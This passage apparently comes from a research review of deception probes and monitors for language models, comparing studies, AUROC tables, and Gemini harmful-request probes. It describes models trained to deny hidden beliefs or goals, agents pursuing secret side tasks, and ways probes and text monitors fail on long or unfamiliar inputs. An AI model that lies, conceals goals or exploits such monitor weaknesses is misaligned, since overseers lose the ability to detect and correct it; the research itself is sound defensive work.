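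Setting a threshold on tokens pooled from all honest replies can flag more of those replies than intended. Suppose 97 honest replies have 100 tokens each and low scores, while three have ten tokens each and high scores. The short replies supply only 0.3% of the tokens, so a threshold at the top 1% of tokens can lie below all their scores. It then flags 3% of honest replies instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to correct this misses more lies but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

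### When the prompt gives away the label

If every lie follows an instruction to deceive, a probe can score well by detecting the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes and one of their own for this problem. They asked language models factual questions under two kinds of system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). One kind made the model a helpful assistant, and the other gave it a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a false answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an assistant.

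In the first version of the test, true answers always followed the assistant prompt and false answers always followed the persona prompt, so the prompt alone determined the label. In the second version, both true and false answers followed the persona prompt. A probe that read only the prompt would score a perfect 1.0 on the first version and 0.5 on the second.

They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

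| Training data for the probe | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth disobeys an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no (Anthropic) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?", asked after each answer (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
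| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer falsely (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A probe that only read the prompt would score 0.5 in the "same prompt" column, so reading the prompt can't fully explain the low scores there. A score of 0.328 means the probe usually ranked the false answer as more truthful. A probe that had learned to associate truth with obedience would make this mistake, because the false answers fit the persona prompt. The last column supports this explanation, since all the earlier probes shown there score below 0.5.

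The new probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, because its training data included true answers that disobeyed instructions. Its scores on the personas are better evidence, since it never trained on them. A similar probe trained without the instructions to give false answers scored 0.899 and 0.885. Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the instruction test and two related ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

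The "helpful AI" probe was built to detect defection, whereas the personas are a test for false statements in a different model. The probe's poor results on the personas are therefore compatible with its success on sleeper agents, but they show that its direction isn't a universal signal of dishonesty.

Training data may matter more than the kind of probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variation in their probes' performance to the choice of instructions in the training data. A single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper estimate. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, blames narrow training data for failures on unfamiliar writing styles. After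 training on more varied styles, his probes reached average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from the training data.

### Why labels for deception are unreliable

Every train drawing came with correct labels because a program had drawn it. Examples of deception don't come with such labels, because whether a false statement is deceptive depends on what the model believes and why it produced the statement. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

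A model's false answer may be a conditioned reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without representing what Alice will believe. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents. Researchers could test this by changing what the model has been told about the person it is answering and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

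Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying. In one test, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, describing how it snapped to attention and kept its voice steady. The test would label this answer a lie, but the model may have treated the request as fiction. When asked who was most likely to write prompts like those in this test, the model often named AI safety researchers.

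A prompt meant to make a model lie can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case saying "I am Qwen" is not a lie.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes states an intention to deceive. Such statements are usually clear evidence, but relying on them makes the task easy in another way. If every positive example contains words about deception, a probe can score well by detecting those words. A high score then wouldn't show that the probe can detect deception the model doesn't write about.

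### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

A harder test uses lies that nobody can identify from the conversation alone. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) includes several such cases. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one in which a user states a harmful intention and the model claims not to know the answer to a question. In another, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In a third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.

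According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors often fail on types of lie they weren't trained on, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. Cooney and colleagues report that the benchmark's probes often had a balanced accuracy close to 50%. This measure averages the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so 50% is no better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues also found errors in the examples with harmful users, so wrong labels may explain some of these failures.

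Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something and looked for evidence that the models believed it. Some versions, for instance, learned that the user is a woman but were trained to deny knowing this. When they translate the user's sentence into French, they use feminine forms and state in their written reasoning that the user is female. If the user asks about her gender, they reply that they have no information about it.

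They compared these trained lies with prompted lies, using three detectors. The first was a probe that followed Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method, and the second was the "Did you lie?" probe. The third used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions, without reading the activations. The table gives median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
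|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop is large, but an AUROC of 0.75 means that the two probes still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply about 75% of the time. Much of the fall in balanced accuracy must therefore come from thresholds that no longer suited the data. A monitor in real use would have the same problem, because there would be no labelled lies for adjusting its threshold.

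The researchers then prompted ordinary models to behave like the versions trained to keep a secret about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on these prompted models, so its lower score on the trained ones probably comes from the training. The other two detectors stayed near 50% even on the prompted models, so they had trouble with this type of lie even without the training.

A separate language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

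### What activations add to the text

A monitor that reads only the conversation can serve as a raw-input baseline for a probe. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) centres on this comparison. The "boost" is how much a monitor's performance improves when it has access to the model's internals.

Results so far are mixed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite several studies, including one by Parrack and colleagues, in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* finds that in earlier work, access to internals helped less than researchers had hoped when the transcript was already enough to determine the answer. It also cites a test on 56 models with hidden behaviours, in which text-only tools did better than tools that used activations.

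Hollinsworth and colleagues report stronger results for probes. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds. Half of the conversations contain a statement that the model should have recognised as false. Most of these false statements contradict something earlier in the conversation. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens.

One study tested its probes on agents that use software tools to carry out a task. Some agents also had instructions to complete a hidden side task that the user had not requested. The best probes detected harmful steps with AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two sets of tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read the agents' actions.

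These leads are small, and the text monitors weren't given the system prompt, whereas the activations may have carried traces of the secret instruction. But detecting the instruction wouldn't be enough to score well, because the steps before an agent began its side task counted as harmless, and a probe that reacted only to the instruction would have wrongly flagged them.

A more decisive experiment used two models that had learned different hidden goals. Both denied having a goal that only one of them had. The conversations had the same structure and the models' reasoning was removed, so a text monitor could do no better than guess, but the probe had an AUROC of 99.5%. With a threshold set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

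The easy-task confound could still affect these results, because researchers had planted these goals too. Training a model on a goal may change its activations whenever that goal comes up, whether or not the model is lying. A model that was trained on many texts about the goal but did not adopt it would be a useful control. However, the probe was not trained on these models' goals, so it would respond to such a change only by accident. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report high scores in the hidden-goal setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed, which suggests that the failure was partly due to those probes or their training data.

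### Probes for harmful requests to Gemini

Probe design matters much more when real inputs differ from the training data. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

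A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens is badly suited to detecting a short attack in a long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average over a 200-token prompt is +2, and the probe flags the attack. Over a 900,000-token prompt, the average is about −1, and the probe misses it.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens triggers an alarm 0.02% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token is less likely to raise an alarm.

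The table shows how several designs performed. The overall error is a weighted average that also includes other tests and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Overall error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
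| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Design found by automated search | 9.74 | 4.76 | 1.72 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.58 | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The probes' miss rates differ by about five points on short attacks but range from under 2% to 99% on long ones. A researcher who tested only short prompts would have had little warning that some of these designs were useless on long ones.

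Both linear probes use the same kind of weighted sum, and changing only how they combine tokens reduces the share of long attacks they miss from 99% to under 2%, so the failures don't come from a lack of layers. However, this change causes many false alarms. The attention probe also works on long prompts after training on them, but this made training 22 times as expensive.

No probe in the table has a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the same prompts. The harmful request is in the text, so the experiment isn't designed to show that activations contain any further information. The probes do cost more than 10,000 times less than a language model. They can also classify the clear cases and refer the rest to a language model. When the probe referred about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, although the margins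 of error were wide.

The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves programs. It started from the attention probe and found a design that beat the original in more than 96% of simulated comparisons. That design was about even with the researchers' own ten-token design, which won 51% of the time. On the train drawings, hand-made mapping networks already scored too high for a search to show an improvement. Here there was room to improve, and both the search and the researchers found probes much better than the attention probe.
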